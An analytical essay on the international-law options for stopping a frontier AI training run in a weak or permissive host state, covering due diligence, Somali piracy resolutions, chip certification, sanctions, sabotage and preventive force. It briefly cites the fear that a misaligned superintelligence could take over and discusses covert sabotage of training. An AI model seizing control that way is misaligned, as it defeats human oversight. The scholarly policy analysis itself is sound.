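On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The judges relied partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Lawyers have since developed this into a duty of due diligence, under which a state must make a reasonable effort to prevent serious harm to other countries but does not have to succeed.

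The judges said that a government's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knows what happens there, or shift the burden of proof. But they let Britain use circumstantial evidence, because it could not collect direct evidence on a shore that Albania controlled. Albania had watched the channel closely enough to fire at British cruisers that May. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. The court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers on the shore saw and heard it.

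A government would find it even harder to claim not to have noticed a 130 MW data centre on its own electricity grid, though it might plausibly say it did not know what the chips were doing. Other governments could weaken this defence by sending that government their evidence and asking for an explanation. The court said a state cannot answer such a request just by saying it does not know. A government that has lost the area to a militia has a better excuse, because it can neither watch the site nor close it.

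In 2011 an international tribunal considered what this duty requires of states that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies. It said the standard should be the same for rich and poor countries, so that companies could not look for "sponsoring States of convenience". The same reasoning would apply to a permissive state that attracts AI developers by asking no questions. But governments would first have to agree on what such a state should prevent, because a training run does not by itself injure anyone abroad, unlike a minefield that endangers every passing ship.

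Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a government from acting against a possible irreversible harm. They acknowledge that the principle's exact legal meaning is still debated. If courts accepted their argument, a state that left dangerous training unregulated would be breaking international law.

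A host that breaks its duty still has the right to exclude foreign forces. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. According to the court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), it found Albania responsible for the explosions by 11 votes to five, but it found unanimously that the British sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty.

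### Helping the host to act

In 2002, Chechen rebels were using the Pankisi Gorge, an ungoverned valley in Georgia, as a base. Russia carried out air strikes there and said Georgia could not or would not stop the rebels. The United States instead sent instructors to train Georgian troops, and Georgia's own forces moved into the gorge that year. Because Georgia announced the operation in advance, many fighters left before it began. An AI developer with the same warning could copy its weights abroad but would struggle to remove thousands of chips.

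Giving the host government training and equipment helps only if it wants to act. A permissive state might prefer money, access to computing power or a promise that its neighbours would accept the same rules. A government at war with a militia might gladly accept help and then use it against its other enemies.

Outside help can also include force. In 2008 Somalia had a recognised transitional government that controlled very little of the country, and pirates were hijacking ships off its coast. That June the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1816, which let states that were cooperating with the government enter Somali waters for six months and use "all necessary means" against piracy. The government had asked for help and had to tell the UN which states it was working with. Because Somalia was still legally sovereign, its government could consent to foreign navies entering its waters,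 though it could hardly have stopped or helped them. A second resolution that December extended the permission to operations on land.

The International Maritime Bureau, an industry body that collects reports from ships, counted 44 attacks by Somali pirates in 2007. Its later figures show a rise and then a rapid fall:

| Year | Attacks | Ships hijacked | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
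| 2008 | 111 | 42 | 38% |
| 2009 | 218 | 47 | 22% |
| 2010 | 219 | 49 | 22% |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 | 12% |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 | 19% |
| 2013 | 15 | 2 | 13% |

The resolution did not quickly reduce attacks. The EU, NATO and an American-led coalition all had warships in the area by 2009, but attacks did not peak until 2011. The permission to enter Somali waters was also of limited use, because pirates increasingly attacked far out in the Indian Ocean, where any navy could already arrest them. The warships may still have prevented a larger rise, and the navies later became more aggressive about seizing the vessels that pirates used as floating bases.

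Many shipowners think they solved much of the problem themselves. Crews kept up their speed, put razor wire around the deck and prepared a locked room from which they could call for help. The pirates' success rate began to fall before the number of attacks did, which fits this view. From about 2011 more countries allowed private armed guards on merchant ships, and pirates did not hijack any ship that carried them. But the use of guards, naval tactics and prosecutions all increased at about the same time, so the annual figures do not show how much each contributed.

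Piracy also depended on conditions on land. Anja Shortland and Federico Varese, who study organised crime, found that local leaders tended to protect pirates where there was little trade to tax, and became less willing to do so where they could earn money from a port. Foreign forces rarely attacked pirates on land. In one attack, in May 2012, EU helicopters destroyed boats and supplies on a beach without landing soldiers. Piracy returned late in 2023, when many warships were busy protecting ships in the Red Sea, which suggests that the earlier campaign had suppressed piracy without removing its causes.

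The Somali precedent would be hard to repeat for an AI site. Piracy was already a crime under international law, whereas no treaty prohibits a training run. All five permanent members of the Security Council wanted safe shipping, and none protected the pirates. The pirates also had to go to sea to earn money, but a developer could stay behind a militia's lines until the training run was over. The Security Council also stated that Resolution 1816 applied only to Somalia and did not create customary international law.

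### Certification and access to chips

Several proposals would restrict the host country's trade to press it to act. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual companies. It would check whether a country's rules on civilian AI met an international standard and whether the country enforced them. Members would refuse to sell specialised chips and other AI inputs to an uncertified country, and would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from that country.

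Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes a similar plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would certify countries' rules on frontier AI, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. He notes that each dual-use product controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips should therefore be easier to withhold than nuclear equipment. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build and thinks they would be much less useful if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power.

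Neither plan can easily handle a country that controls only part of its territory. If the agency refused to certify Moldova because of a data centre in Transnistria, it would punish a government whose police cannot reach the building. If it did certify Moldova, somebody would have to keep imported chips from reaching Transnistria. Certification works best against a permissive state, which can change its laws and has a legitimate economy to protect.

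The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, already grades countries in this way, and Trager and colleagues use it as a model. Banks take extra precautions with countries on its blacklist, which has persuaded many governments to change their laws. But the scam compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand kept growing after the task force blacklisted Myanmar in October 2022. The militias there could make money whether or not foreign banks trusted the country, and the military government had more urgent concerns.

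A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would leave outsiders with even fewer choices. Only members could own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to remove or permanently disable every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. Under ordinary treaty law, the draft could not bind a country that never joined, though members could refuse to sell that country chips.

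The draft includes a precedent for territories that most countries do not recognise. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the United States. Somaliland could presumably accept AI inspectors under a similar arrangement. A militia could too, but the draft calls for access within 24 hours of a request and makes nations responsible for providing it. Myanmar's government could therefore be in breach if a commander in Kayin closed the road to inspectors.

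Refusing to supply chips would do little to stop a site that already had enough for one more training run. Cutting off its electricity or fuel could work much sooner, as Thailand's pressure on the scam compounds suggests, but only if a neighbouring country supplied them and was willing to stop.

### Sanctions

Sanctions can reach people and businesses outside the chip trade. A government could freeze the assets of the developer's owners, refuse them visas, or threaten to sanction banks and fuel traders that served the site. To put pressure on a militia, it would usually have to sanction individual leaders. Britain imposed sanctions on the Kayin commander Saw Chit Thu in December 2023 and the United States followed in May 2025, but neither measure ended the scam industry in his territory.

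The general evidence on sanctions is mixed. The economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues judged them at least partly successful in about a third of cases. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier version of their study and accepted only five. He thought military force had decided the outcome in some of the others. Both results probably understate the effect of threats, because the governments that most fear sanctions may give in before anyone imposes them.

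The developer could also finish training before sanctions had much effect, since sanctions often take years to hurt a ruler and the example training run takes 90 days. Governments would have a better chance of deterring the host if they announced the penalties before anyone built a site, when the host would still lose little by refusing the project.

### Sabotage

A government that cannot persuade the host might try to disrupt the training secretly. The best-known comparable case is Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, so the attack only slowed the programme.

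In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on sabotage. They expect that no powerful state would let a rival use AI to gain permanent dominance. A threatened state would first spy on the rival's project, then secretly degrade the training, and in an extreme case might attack the data centre or threaten other assets. If every major state expected this, none would have much reason to race ahead. The paper calls this balance "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

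They also argue that a government could not easily protect its project. No defence can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars and would make the data centre very hard to expand.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such deterrence would require states to have clear limits that others could monitor, the ability to sabotage a project that crossed them, and a credible willingness to do so. Security at the major AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to observe the projects and interfere. The paper describes large training runs as relatively easy to sabotage, but says governments may be too slow to develop the methods in time.

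Wildeford rejects the theory in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the practical task is to make those threats more stable. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum say deterrence would have the advantage of slowing both sides, but warn that it risks military escalation.

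The theory is mainly about rival powers that can hurt each other. A militia could not sabotage an American or Chinese project in return, so deterrence would not be mutual. Outsiders would therefore risk less by acting, but the developer might also be harder to deter, particularly if it planned to publish the weights after a single run.

Secret sabotage is legally safer than an air strike. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, consider corrupting Chinese training data. They conclude that this would probably not amount to a use of force and that international law does not prohibit cyber sabotage as such. It could still be illegal intervention if it aimed to coerce China in matters China has a right to decide for itself. Governments disagree about whether cyber operations that fall short of intervention can also be illegal.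 France considers a cyberattack that causes effects on its territory a breach of its sovereignty, while Britain does not recognise a separate rule against violating sovereignty.

### Force without the host's consent

The UN Charter forbids a state to use force on another's territory unless the host consents, the Security Council authorises it, or the state is defending itself against an armed attack. If the host refuses and the Council cannot agree, self-defence is the only legal basis left. Some governments say self-defence allows a state to attack a non-state group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group itself.

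*Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks 2012) gives the most influential account of this test, drawing on two centuries of state practice. The test applies when a group has carried out an armed attack from another country and still poses a threat. If the host is willing and able to stop the group, the victim state must leave the matter to the host. If the host is unwilling or unable, the victim state may use necessary and proportionate force there without the host's consent. Israel has used this argument to justify operations in Lebanon, Turkey to justify operations in Iraq, and Russia to justify its 2002 air strikes in Georgia. The United States criticised the Russian strikes, although it accepts the test.

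Deeks thought the test was too vague to restrain anyone, so she proposed factors for a state to consider. The state should seek the host's consent or cooperation first, ask it to deal with the threat, and give it time to answer. It should also make a reasonable assessment of the host's control and capacity, and consider the host's own plan and past behaviour. But asking the host can ruin the operation. American officials did not warn Pakistan before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's house because they feared a leak.

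Many lawyers deny that the test is law. A rule of customary international law needs consistent practice and evidence that states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Opinio Juris' *The Seemingly Inexorable March of “Unwilling or Unable” Through the Academy* (2015) criticises scholars for citing Deeks as proof of the rule, although she admitted finding no case where states clearly said they applied it out of legal obligation. Deeks and a co-author later argued in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* that a growing number of states accept the test, but acknowledged that its status is debated. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 member states, opposes attempts to reinterpret the Charter's rule on self-defence.

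"Unable" is harder to justify than "unwilling" as a ground for using force, because a government that has lost territory in a war may have done nothing wrong, while one that knowingly protects an armed group has. *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* cites scholars who go further and argue that violence by a private group is not an "armed attack" under the UN Charter. On that view, Myanmar's weakness in Kayin would not give any other government the right to bomb a building there.

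### Whether training is an armed attack

Even if a government accepts Deeks's test, the test would usually not cover an AI developer, because the developer has not attacked anybody. Corn and Jensen considered the stronger case of a rival state's whole AI programme and concluded that China's development of AI was "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, few experts now think that a state must wait until an enemy has struck, but few accept preventive self-defence, meaning force against a threat that may develop later. The traditional standard comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote after a British raid in 1837 that the danger must leave "no moment for deliberation". An attack on a 90-day training run would be hard to justify under that standard,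 because governments would have plenty of time to deliberate.

Supporters of a looser standard say that the last chance to prevent an attack matters more than how soon the attack will come. This argument has some force for AI, because once training ends, the developer can copy the weights to many countries, and no strike could destroy every copy. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives two reasons a government might fear waiting: a rival could gain military dominance very quickly, or a misaligned superintelligence could take over.

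However, a government that attacked the site would be acting on a prediction about an unfinished model, without knowing whether the model would be dangerous or whether anyone meant to use it against other countries. A rule that allowed attacks on this basis would apply to every frontier data centre, including those in the United States and China. The legal case for an attack would be much stronger if somebody had already used an earlier model from the site in a cyberattack that killed people, and was preparing to do it again with a better one.

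### A treaty that would authorise attacks

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would deal with this problem in advance by allowing "Protective Actions" under Article XII against members and non-members if there is credible evidence that they are developing superintelligence or intend to do so soon. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, governments would first have to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. They could not use an attack to take territory or change a government, and would have to stop once the threat was gone.

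The draft's definitions make this power very broad, because they presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. The limit is 10^24 FLOP, which about 320 H100s could reach in 90 days. A state could therefore claim a right to bomb a site that drew less than half a megawatt, even if its operators were only trying to build a slightly better chatbot. The technical body's director could also lower the limit for 30 days, with immediate effect, if waiting would pose a security risk.

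A member could also act before the other members approved. The treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would review each attack afterwards and could recommend penalties if the attack was unnecessary or disproportionate. But the council's active decisions need consensus, so either country could probably block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues cite the self-defence article of the UN Charter and precedents such as Stuxnet and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. They acknowledge that precedents show a measure is feasible, not that it will work. Precedents also don't make an attack lawful. Treaty members could promise not to retaliate against each other for a Protective Action, but they could not waive the rights of a country that never joined. Members' duties under the UN Charter would also take priority over their duties under the treaty.

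Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in June 1981 is closer to a strike on a training site than a raid on terrorists is, because Israel wanted to prevent a future capability. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the bombing unanimously. Historians still disagree about its effect. It destroyed the reactor, but Iraq afterwards put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. A developer that had already copied its weights and methods elsewhere could also start again at smaller sites.

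The laws of war would also restrict the choice of target. Attackers must treat a data centre as civilian unless it makes, or is intended to make, an effective contribution to military action, according to ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026). If a site serves both soldiers and civilians, the attacker must also weigh the harm to civilians and consider less destructive methods. Some banks in the Emirates reported outages after Iran struck Amazon's data centres in 2026, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Striking an isolated site that only trained one model would pose fewer such problems, since no hospital or bank would depend on it. But if the model had no military purpose, the attacker might have trouble showing that the building was a lawful target.

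### Hosts with a nuclear-armed patron

A territory without a protector can be exposed to foreign military action, as Somalia has been. Foreign navies entered its waters, American aircraft have struck targets on land since 2007, and no outside power threatened to retaliate. A militia in Kayin would be somewhat safer because Thailand and China would both object to a foreign attack near their interests, but neither has promised to defend the militia.

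Russia has troops in Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria. When Georgia tried to retake South Ossetia's capital in August 2008, Russian forces drove its army out within days and advanced deep into Georgia. Russia also has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, so it could block a resolution like the one on Somali piracy. In June 2009 it vetoed an extension of the UN observer mission in Abkhazia, and the observers had to leave. Georgia could legally invite inspectors to a data centre in Abkhazia, but they could not get there safely.

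A patron may not defend every site on territory it protects. Russia had aircraft and air defences in Syria from 2015, but it let Israel bomb Iranian targets there hundreds of times. It evidently did not consider those targets worth a war with Israel. Outsiders thinking of attacking a data centre in Transnistria would have to guess how much Russia valued the site. Even a strike that the patron tolerated could go wrong. The Israeli and Russian militaries kept a hotline to avoid accidents, but in September 2018 Syrian air defences, firing during an Israeli raid, shot down a Russian aircraft by mistake and killed 15 people.

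The danger of misjudgement could be greater if the target was an advanced AI project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that leaders in a crisis might have to decide quickly while coping with huge amounts of AI-generated data. Some of the analysts it cites fear that superintelligence could help one state find another's nuclear submarines or block its missiles, though others doubt this. A nuclear-armed patron might therefore see an attack on the site as an attempt to disarm it, while the attacker might see leaving the site alone as equally dangerous.

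Other governments can also hold a territory's patron responsible. In a 2004 case about prisoners in Transnistria, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible because the territory's authorities survived thanks to Russian support. The court also held Moldova responsible for not doing what it still could, although Moldova did not control the area. The judgment concerned human rights, and Russia left the court's system in 2022, so the ruling would not settle a dispute about AI. But by the same reasoning, governments could complain to Moscow as well as to Transnistria's leaders.

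The Russian government might give in to pressure if the developer was only a private tenant, since it turned against bitcoin miners in occupied Donbas when they no longer suited it. If Russia wanted the model for its own use, other governments would have to treat the site as part of Russia's AI programme, and attacking it would carry the same risks as attacking a data centre near Moscow.
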